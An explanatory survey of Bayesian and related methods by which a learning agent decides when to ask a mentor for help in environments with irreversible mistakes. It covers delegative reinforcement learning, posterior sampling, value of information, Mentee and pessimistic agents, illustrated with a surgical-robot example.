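# Bayesian inference for deciding when to ask for help: its computational limits and the alternatives

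## Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions, observing what happens and adjusting to the numerical rewards it receives. Most of the theory assumes that a bad action does little lasting harm, which is reasonable for many tasks. But in surgery and driving, later performance cannot make up for some errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call any such error a catastrophe, whether it is a serious medical mistake or an attack on a power grid.

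One way for a system to learn such tasks is to ask a supervisor for help, which requires a rule for when to ask. Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, provides one. The system keeps a probability for each way the world might be, and asks for help when those probabilities make acting alone too risky. In complex environments, the exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so researchers also work on approximations and on rules that don't need these probabilities.

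### The agent, the mentor and regret

A surgical robot with a human surgeon on call is an example of an agent with a mentor. At each time step, the robot observes a state (the position of its instruments, the camera picture and the patient's vital signs) and picks an action, such as cutting, clamping or withdrawing. A new state follows, partly by chance, and the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 for that step. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a probability for each possible next state (the transition probabilities), and a reward function. Its one real restriction is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. If the robot knew the transition probabilities, it could find the best policy by computation alone,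 but it doesn't know them, so it has to learn.

Regret measures the reward lost while learning. It is the surgeon's expected total reward over T time steps minus the robot's, with both starting from the same state. Most papers compare the agent with the best possible policy, but *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the mentor, who may be good but not perfect. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T. If regret were the square root of T, for example, the robot would have lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per step would have fallen from 0.01 to 0.001.

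Because the comparison uses two separate runs, it captures the lasting harm of a permanent mistake. If the robot severs an artery at the first step, the patient in the surgeon's run is still alive, and the gap between the runs widens at every step. Other definitions judge the agent only against the best it could do from its current situation. Once nothing can help the patient, every action is equally good, so the robot performs perfectly by that standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) acknowledge in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that their own criterion would count an agent as optimal even if it had entered a "hell" state with no exit.

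### Why trial and error is normally acceptable

An agent that only ever takes the action it currently thinks best may never find a better one, so learning algorithms explore. A common method has the agent act at random for a small fraction ε of the time. The theoretical reason for exploring, according to *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that proofs that a method converges on a good policy generally require the agent to visit every state often enough. More refined methods use optimistic estimates for whatever the agent has not tried. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes R-MAX as adding a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent does not yet know well. This makes unfamiliar actions attractive, which is dangerous when a mistake could be permanent, as in surgery.

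Two assumptions make this tolerable. The first is that the agent returns to the starting state after each episode, like a player restarting a video game, so a mistake affects only the episode in which it happens. The second, for a single unbroken run, is that from any state, some policy can take the agent to any other. Researchers call such an MDP communicating or ergodic, though usage varies. Moldovan and Abbeel explain informally that in an ergodic environment, any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They object that papers present the assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover by itself after a crash. A single state that the agent can never leave breaks the assumption, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that research on safe reinforcement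 learning often deals with such "fatal states".

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, point out that an agent need not be able to return to the same state, so long as it can return to the same level of reward. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward remains achievable after any finite sequence of actions. To guarantee that an agent achieves this average, they also require recovery to be fast enough that the reward lost through k bad steps grows more slowly than k. For any countable collection of environments that meet both conditions, they prove that a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average in all of them. These conditions are much weaker than requiring every state to be reachable, but they still exclude environments where a mistake can permanently lower the best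 achievable average.

An unforgiving environment contains traps, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as states that force regret to grow at least linearly with time once the agent enters them. Algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they come across, and the usual guarantees either rule traps out or allow the agent to fall into them during training.

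An agent could do its exploring in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. However, Kosoy points out that a simulation may not capture every detail of the physical world, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in deployment that the laboratory did not contain. Their argument rests on an empirical claim, not a theorem. A simulator may well be enough for a narrow machine in a closed setting, but this is much less convincing for a robot that has to operate on patients whose anatomy differs from anything in its training.

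### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state where it earns 0 forever. It cannot leave either state, and nothing in the starting state shows which action leads where. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

No algorithm can guarantee a good result here. There are two possible environments, one where the first action leads to Heaven and one where the second does. Let p be the probability that the agent picks the first action. The agent has no evidence before it chooses, so p is the same in both environments. A wrong choice loses T − 1 units of reward, one for each step after the first. The expected regret is then (1 − p)(T − 1) in one environment and p(T − 1) in the other. These add up to T − 1, so at least one is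 (T − 1)/2 or more, which grows linearly with T. The agent learns which environment it is in as soon as it acts, but by then it can't undo a wrong choice.

The example predates the recent work on mentors. Marcus Hutter used it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he called it "HeavenHell". There he changed the scoring so that a wrong first move counts as one wrong decision rather than a lifetime of lost reward. He reasons that one should not blame somebody too much for a single choice made with too little information. That seems a fair way to grade learners, but it doesn't protect the patient from the learner's mistake.

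Better inference does not help either. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter shows that a Bayesian policy attains the best long-run average reward in every environment of a class if any single policy can. No policy can do so in both environments of Heaven or Hell, and a Bayesian agent that gives each a probability of one half is indifferent between the two actions.

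So the agent needs some help from outside. The designer may know enough to tell it which actions are safe, as much of the work on constrained MDPs (MDPs with safety limits added) assumes. Or the agent may have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain but has nobody to ask, and finds that sublinear regret is still impossible if every input is far from anything the agent knows. The remaining option is to give the agent a mentor it can ask for help.

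A mentor lets the agent learn about an action without trying it. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs only one query to achieve zero regret, because the mentor shows it the action that leads to Heaven and the agent takes it. Kosoy argues that learning from a mentor is also practical, because people who can already do a task know where its traps are, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to specify formally. A surgeon, for example, may find it easier to take over from a robot at the right moment than to list in advance everything the robot must not do.

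All this depends on how good the mentor is. If the surgeon knows no better than the robot which action leads to Hell, the robot can match the surgeon perfectly and still lose half its patients. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### Two demands on an agent that asks

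Plaut and colleagues require both the agent's regret against the mentor and its number of queries to be sublinear in T. The first condition ensures that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the second that it eventually works almost entirely without help.

An agent can easily achieve low regret or few queries without achieving the other. A robot that calls the surgeon at every step has no regret relative to the surgeon but is of no benefit to the hospital, while one that never calls will eventually kill someone. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and queries as separate objectives because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Constant asking can also lead to poor performance when the agent is compared with the best possible policy. Kosoy's analysis requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some small probability.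 An agent that always defers to such an advisor stays safe but may perform poorly forever.

To meet both demands, the agent must draw conclusions about situations in which it has not asked from those in which it has.

### Bayes' rule and the two kinds of uncertainty

The Bayesian way to draw such conclusions starts from a list of hypotheses, each a candidate description of how the environment behaves. The prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

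posterior of a hypothesis = (prior × probability of the evidence under that hypothesis) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

Suppose the robot is about to cut and considers two hypotheses: the tissue is ordinary, with a prior of 0.9, or a blood vessel lies just beneath it, with a prior of 0.1. A sensor registers a faint pulse, which happens 80% of the time over a vessel and 10% of the time over ordinary tissue. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a pulse gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a vessel and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for ordinary tissue, so the posterior probability of a vessel is 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.47. A second, independent reading that also shows a pulse raises it to about 0.88. If the first reading had shown no pulse, the probability would have dropped to about 0.02.

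The mentor's actions are also evidence. Each of Kosoy's hypotheses describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour, so a mentor's choice can shift the probabilities as a sensor reading does. If surgeons go around the spot 99% of the time when there is a vessel and 30% of the time when there is none, seeing the surgeon go around it raises the probability of a vessel from 0.47, its value after one pulse reading, to about 0.75.

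A posterior also lets the agent distinguish uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) from uncertainty that comes from chance (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose cutting over a vessel causes serious bleeding 30% of the time, and cutting ordinary tissue does so 1% of the time. If the probability of a vessel is 0.47, the robot should expect bleeding with a probability of about 15%. Most of that figure reflects ignorance about which tissue the robot is facing, and more evidence would push the estimate towards 30% or 1%. Suppose the robot fully understands another patient's tissue, and this cut causes bleeding in that patient 15% of the time. This uncertainty comes from chance, so more evidence would not change the estimate. A robot that asked for help whenever an outcome was uncertain would keep asking about the second patient forever, and would fail the requirement that its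 queries become rare.

Mixing the two up can also be dangerous. Moldovan and Abbeel represent the agent's uncertainty as a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. They give an example of a policy that is safe under the average of those transition probabilities but unsafe under the belief itself. Suppose the robot's instrument is stuck, and the robot thinks it equally likely that pulling back always frees it and that pulling back never does. On average each pull works half the time. In a model built from that average, ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, so it looks safe to keep pulling. Under the belief itself, there is a one-in-two chance that the instrument never comes free. In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two MDPs are equally likely and each has a way back, but by a different route, so the agent is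 certain that a way back exists but cannot rely on finding it.

### What Bayesian asking requires

Plaut, Zhu and Russell name two requirements for using Bayesian inference to decide when to ask, the first being a prior that contains the true description of the world or an approximation to it. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. In the example, if a faulty sensor produced the pulse and the robot had no hypothesis about faulty sensors, repeated readings would make it almost certain that a vessel was present when there was none. If there were instead a vessel with no detectable pulse, and the robot had no hypothesis about such vessels, it would be confident that no vessel was present and about to cut.

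The second requirement is an environment in which the agent can compute or at least approximate the posterior. The sum in Bayes' rule has one term for every hypothesis, which meant two terms in the example. A finite list of possible environments can satisfy both requirements, and Kosoy's proof assumes such a list. Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider this assumption unrealistic in many settings, where an agent never sees exactly the same input twice. Their method measures how far a new situation is from earlier ones instead of computing a posterior.

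## How a Bayesian agent decides when to ask

A posterior gives the probability of each hypothesis, and the agent must use those probabilities to choose between acting and asking. Under the simplest rule, the agent calculates the expected value of the best action it could take alone, and takes that action only if its value is higher than the expected value of asking minus a penalty for asking.

### The expected-loss threshold

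Suppose a cut is worth 1 to the surgical robot if it is safe and −100 if it causes a disaster. The surgeon can always secure the 1, but calling her costs 0.2, so asking is worth 0.8. If p is the probability of disaster, cutting alone is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

This is more than 0.8 only if p is below 0.2/101, about 0.2% or 1 in 505. With a mentor who always secures the good outcome, the threshold is the penalty for asking divided by the difference in value between the good and bad outcomes. A less reliable mentor raises the threshold. If the surgeon herself causes a disaster in 0.1% of cuts, it rises by 0.1 percentage points, to about 0.3%.

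Statisticians have used thresholds like this for decades. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses Chow's rule, published in 1970, for a classifier that may decline to label an example. If a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of 0.2, the classifier should give a label only when it is more than 80% sure. The robot's loss for asking for help is also 0.2, but its loss for a mistake is 101, so it has to be more than 99.8% sure.

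In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived a similar threshold for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut estimated the probability that someone reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. A wrong guess was a small nuisance, so LookOut could act on much weaker evidence than the robot can.

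### How much evidence the robot needs

Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability of disaster, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then makes a series of observations, each twice as likely if the cut is safe as if it is not, so each one halves the odds of disaster. After five observations the odds are 1 to 288, or about 0.35%, which is still too high. After six they are 1 to 576, or about 0.17%, and the robot can cut.

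A much stricter threshold would require only a few more observations. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, ten observations would be enough. But this assumes the observations are independent. If a single faulty sensor produced all six readings, they might provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of disaster would still be about 5%.

*Classification with Rejection* points out that an agent using such a rule needs to know only which side of the threshold a probability is on. The classifier above makes the same decision whether the probability is 88% or 96%, and the robot asks for help whether it estimates the risk at 40% or 50%. But the robot does have to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. If the true risk is 1% and the robot believes it is 0.1%, it cuts and gets an average of −0.01, when asking would have given it 0.8. The opposite error makes it ask when it could have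 cut, which loses only about 0.1. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact posterior probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This objection is much more serious when the threshold is 0.2% than when it is 20%, because small probabilities are harder to estimate and the errors lead to larger losses.

### Asking in terms of the value of information

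The same rule can compare several questions. For each question, the agent considers every possible answer, works out the value of its best action after hearing that answer, and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of information is this average minus the value of the best action the agent could take without asking. The agent asks only if the question's value of information is greater than the value lost by asking it.

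Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into agents based on large language models. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the agents prompted the language model for probabilities, and prompted it again after each imagined answer instead of applying Bayes' rule. The stakes were also low. A correct animal guess was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a language model can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

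*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for having the user answer, and assumes that the agent acts as soon as it receives the answer. This one-step calculation leaves out any help the answer might give with later decisions, because a multi-step calculation is far harder. When the method values an action, it also counts what the agent can do after the user corrects it. That makes sense for an assistant that has misunderstood a request, but not for mistakes that can't be corrected, such as a fatal cut in surgery.

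### Asking with a sample of possible worlds

*Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) applies the threshold to agents that act over many steps without knowing how their environment works. The agents cannot see the state directly and have to infer it from noisy observations, a setting called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At any step, the agent can ask an expert which action is best, but each question incurs a fixed penalty.

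The agent considers many possible models of its environment. For each model m and action a, it computes Q_m(a), the total discounted reward it can expect if m is true, it takes a now, and it acts as well as possible afterwards. It then averages the shortfall from each model's best action:

expected loss of a = sum over all m of P(m) × [Q_m(best action under m) − Q_m(a)]

Here P(m) is the posterior probability of m. The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss. If this loss is greater than the loss from a query, the agent asks. Otherwise, it takes the action.

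Suppose the robot assigns a 2% probability to there being a blood vessel beneath the tissue. Cutting straight loses 101 if there is a vessel and nothing if there isn't, so its expected loss is 2.02. Going around the spot loses nothing if there is a vessel, but wastes time worth 0.5 if there isn't, so its expected loss is 0.49. Going around is therefore better than cutting, but asking is better still if a query adds a loss of 0.2. If a query added a loss of 1, the robot would go around without asking.

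The rule accounts for lasting harm because Q_m includes later rewards. As a simplification, the agent chooses as if all its uncertainty about the model would disappear after the next step, so without queries it would never take an action just to find out which model is right.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues could not compute the average over all models, so they used a sample of 50. When the expert answers a query, the agent reduces the weight of models whose best action differs from the answer. The researchers did not rule these models out, partly because experts make mistakes and partly because doing so would have eliminated most of the sample very quickly. Every 100 interactions, the agent draws a new sample that fits its experience better. Resampling takes a lot of computation because the agent has to find a good policy for every model it draws.

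The paper's formula called for over 3,000 models to estimate the expected loss reliably. The paper reports good results with 50, but warns that the risk may look smaller than it is if only a few models keep a high weight. The sample can also miss a rare danger. If dangerous models make up 1% of the posterior, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 is dangerous. The agent would then see no risk, even though the true risk might be five times its threshold.

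### What the experiments found

Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems with 2 to 26 states. In the smallest, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen or open a door. Agents that could ask performed fairly steadily from the start because they could rely on the expert's answers while they learned, and they generally asked less over time. Their performance still dipped occasionally on problems that require an exact sequence of moves.

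Doshi, Pineau and Roy's *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, an earlier version of the work, compared agents that did not learn, agents that learned only from experience, and agents that could also ask. The table shows how far each fell short of the best possible reward, so lower numbers are better.

| Problem | States | Learning with queries | Learning without queries | No learning |
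|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 |
| Hallway | 57 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Queries helped in every case, and learning without them sometimes did worse than not learning at all. The Hallway figure in the table comes from a version in which Doshi and colleagues told the agent which states could follow which. Without this information, the problem was too large for the agent to learn, and after 50 attempts it was still asking at nearly every step.

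They also tried standard planning methods on a small dialogue problem in which the model itself was uncertain. The methods worked with four possible models but produced poor solutions with 48.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that the agent makes only a finite number of queries. It asks only when its models imply different actions, so each answer is evidence against at least one of them. It also has no reason to distinguish between models whose values differ by less than the penalty for a query.

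Their performance guarantee is weaker when mistakes are permanent. It allows for a small probability, at each step, that the agent misjudges the risk and receives the worst possible reward forever. Suppose this probability is 1% and the agent discounts each later step by a further 1%, so that it plans roughly 100 steps ahead. Their formula then guarantees only an almost even mix of near-optimal performance and the worst reward forever. They expect much better results in practice, because in most problems the agent can eventually leave any state. That is true of the problems they tested, which restart periodically, but it doesn't help an agent that may enter a state it can't leave.

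### Posterior sampling

Averaging over many models at every step takes a lot of computation. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, takes less. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its posterior probability, and acts as if it were true. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing treatments in medical trials (*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, 2025). If one treatment has a 70% probability of being the best, the next patient has a 70% chance of getting it. The other treatments still get tried, but less often as evidence against them builds up.

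Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed a version of Thompson sampling for MDPs that Strens had introduced. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP from the posterior, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends, so it solves only one planning problem per episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Thompson sampling a common approximation to the fully Bayesian approach, but Osband and colleagues say their method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal solution. They do prove that its expected regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly as the square root of time.

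*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) shows that, for any prior, the regret of posterior sampling eventually grows at the best rate any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the agent can sample exactly from its posterior and plan exactly for the MDP it draws. Goo and Hong note that exact inference may still be difficult for a general prior.

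Both results depend on episodes that restart. Without restarts, posterior sampling can lead an agent to act recklessly. If the surgical robot assigned a 10% probability to disaster, it would draw the "safe" hypothesis nine times out of ten and cut, even though cutting has an expected value of −9.1, so it needs a separate check before it acts.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, adds such a check to posterior sampling. An earlier essay on a similar setting, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an expected-loss threshold, and a comment on the essay explains how to set it for an agent that plans h steps ahead. The mentor is imperfect, so asking also leads to some loss. If the agent tolerates an expected loss proportional to h^(−1/3) per step, its total loss from acting alone grows as h^(2/3), and so does the bound on the number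 of queries. With a stricter threshold of h^(−1/2), the loss from acting alone would grow only as h^(1/2), but the bound on queries would grow as fast as h.

In the 2019 paper, Kosoy replaced the expected loss with a simpler test based on what the mentor might do. The agent knows the reward function and has a list of N hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, all equally likely at first. The agent then works as follows:

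1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up the best long-run action in the current state under that hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis it has not discarded. If there is any hypothesis under which the mentor would never take the action, the agent delegates, which means that the mentor chooses and takes an action instead. Otherwise, the agent takes the action itself.
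4. It updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cut-off η.

If the agent discards its sampled hypothesis before the interval ends, it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, or delegates if no action passes.

The check works because Kosoy's mentor never enters a trap. The mentor also takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε in every state. Both conditions must hold under every hypothesis on the list. If the true hypothesis is still on the list and the agent's action passes the check, the mentor would sometimes take that action in the real environment, so the action cannot lead into a trap. The agent doesn't have to work out how bad each possible disaster would be.

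The cut-off η lets the agent take small risks. Without it, a single one-in-a-billion hypothesis could make the agent keep delegating. In the surgical example, the surgeon would never cut at this spot if cutting were dangerous, so the robot delegates as long as it keeps the dangerous hypothesis. If η is 0.2% and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 10%, the robot discards it after six favourable observations, the same number as under the expected-loss rule.

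### Why the number of queries is limited

The agent delegates a chosen action only when its hypotheses disagree about the mentor. Hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η must imply that the mentor takes the action more than a fraction ε of the time, and others with a combined probability of at least η must imply that the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor therefore helps the agent learn which hypotheses are true. The agent has only a limited amount to learn about a list of N hypotheses, so the expected number of queries is at most proportional to ln N ÷ (ηε), as Kosoy shows.

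A lower cut-off η thus means more queries, but a higher one makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the probability of that mistake by η(N − 1), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.2%, the bound is almost 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would require a cut-off of about 0.001%. If the agent goes from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 while keeping the bound at 1%, the limit on its queries rises more than 300-fold.

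The essay on the earlier setting assumes that the mentor in effect knows the true environment, which it describes as unrealistic. It also proves a weaker result for a mentor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent ends up doing about as well as anyone could with those beliefs.

### The price of a longer list

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, so the agent plans about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If h is large enough, and the designer chooses T and η to suit it, the average regret per step under any hypothesis on the list is at most

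C × N^(3/2) × (ln N)^(1/4) × [(1/ε + A)(t + 1)]^(1/4) × h^(−1/4)

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and t reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. Total regret therefore grows as h^(3/4), which is sublinear. The number of queries grows roughly as h^(1/4), so an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead needs only about ten times as many. No episode ever restarts, and the environment may contain traps. However, the designer has to fix the planning horizon in advance.

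The factor N^(3/2) is the bound's main weakness. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon 64 times longer to keep the same guarantee, and multiplying it by ten requires a horizon a million times longer. Part of this growth comes from requiring a guarantee for every hypothesis. The bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses grows only as N^(1/2), and Kosoy multiplies it by N to cover the worst case. These are upper limits, so the agent may do much better in practice. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions, but leaves them to future work.

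The finite list also makes the method computable. At every step, the agent goes through the list once to check its action and again to update its probabilities, and it needs an optimal policy for every hypothesis in advance. This is easy for a thousand hypotheses about a small environment. But a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities would have to include many combinations of them, and the number of possible MDPs grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. A shorter list takes less computation but is more likely to leave out the true hypothesis, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues later did without a list of world-models by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

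## Bayesian agents with very broad hypotheses

If a short list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, the posterior may give no sign of it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that with independent observations, the posterior then settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth would.

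The closest hypothesis can still be badly wrong about the risk. Suppose a type of cut causes bleeding 8% of the time, but the surgical robot considers only two possibilities, 1% and 30%, and gives them equal prior probability. After it observes the surgeon make 100 such cuts, eight of which bleed, the odds are about 108 to 1 in favour of the 1% hypothesis. After 200 cuts and 16 bleeds, they are about 11,600 to 1. The robot is now almost certain of a risk that is one-eighth of the true rate, so it calculates little benefit from asking for help.

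The obvious remedy is a longer list of hypotheses, and some theorists include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The prior can't treat infinitely many hypotheses as equally likely, so it favours simple ones. A hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of about 2^−n. Prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction, and the agent that maximizes expected reward under it is called AIXI. The environments AIXI considers need not be MDPs. They can depend on their whole history, contain traps, and change their rules over time.

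Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider this class so large that assuming it contains the truth is harmless. But Kosoy's bounds grow with the number of hypotheses, so they give no guarantee for an infinite list. An agent with such a list needs different rules for asking for help and different guarantees.

### Why the agent can't explore everything

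A broad class of hypotheses makes exploration more dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current situation. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume only that the true environment offers no way to earn almost the maximum reward forever. They prove that, for an agent meeting this fairly weak standard, any event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

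For the proof, suppose the agent has jumped off a roof n times and never does so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it jump n + 1 would lead to the maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to jump again. The same argument applies after every jump. If each jump has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

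AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may avoid this outcome. It weighs the expected benefit of each experiment against the reward it would give up, and it may eventually stop experimenting for good. But it may then never discover a much better policy that a mentor could have shown it.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues therefore designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps one posterior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

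The information gained from a stretch of experience is the relative entropy between the posterior after it and the posterior before it. Mentee can't know in advance what it will see, so it averages this quantity over its own predictions. Let G(m, k) be the information that it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. The probability of deferring is

sum over m ≥ 1 and k < m of [1 ÷ (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)}

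where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. The sum includes recent values of G as well as the current one because some lessons take several steps. If ten steps with the mentor looked informative a moment ago, Mentee still has some chance of deferring for the rest of them.

In the earlier surgical example, a robot that puts the probability of a vessel at 0.47 expects to learn about 0.45 bits from seeing whether the surgeon goes around the spot. Once the probability reaches 0.99, it expects to learn only about 0.035 bits. Because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

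However, this rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do. The robot expects to learn 0.035 bits whether a wrong cut would leave a scratch or kill the patient. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe but that the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee, because it may misjudge a new situation and end up in a disaster while trying to earn reward.

In the experiments, Mentee acted on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The grid was a much easier setting than the one in the theorems, because Mentee only had to work out what each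 square contained and which directions the mentor might take from it, and it could treat every square separately.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter address the danger that Mentee leaves open, which is that the agent makes a mistake while pursuing reward. Their agent selects world-models in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β. It scores each policy by the worst result that any of these models predicts and picks the policy with the highest score.

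Suppose the robot gives ordinary tissue a probability of 97%, a vessel 2%, and everything else 1%. With β at 0.95, ordinary tissue alone is enough, and the robot plans as if there were no vessel. With β at 0.98, it must add the vessel, and it judges a straight cut by what happens if the vessel is there. The robot therefore either ignores the 2% risk or treats it as certain, depending on β. The expected-loss threshold instead weighs each danger by its probability.

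A pessimist rarely tries anything new, so the agent needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step it decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
2. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2.
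4. It asks if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

All values lie between 0 and 1. If X exceeds Y by 0.5 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks a quarter of the time. The second condition in step 4 covers the case where every available policy might earn nothing from now on. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above some small positive number, so this case arises only finitely often.

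They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. They also compare the agent with a mentor who takes over in the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap could still match the mentor. Protection against traps requires a separate theorem.

### Why pessimists respect precedent

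That theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c_E × w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time, so if E ever happens, it happens first while the mentor is choosing the action. Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior probability, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. If E is some unforeseen catastrophe that the mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it either.

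The proof relies on a second environment, μ_E, which is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Its program is only slightly longer than μ's, so a broad enough class contains it. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio between their probabilities, c_E. If μ_E is among the top models, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore takes some other action or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

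The last step is to show that μ_E stays among the top models. Bad luck can lower the posterior probability of a true hypothesis, but large drops are unlikely. For example, the probability that it ever falls to 1% of its starting value or lower is at most 1%. The same limit applies to μ_E because its posterior probability stays in a fixed ratio to that of the true hypothesis. The prior probability of μ_E is c_E × w(μ), so a designer who wants a failure probability of at most 1% has to set 1 − β to about 1% of that value.

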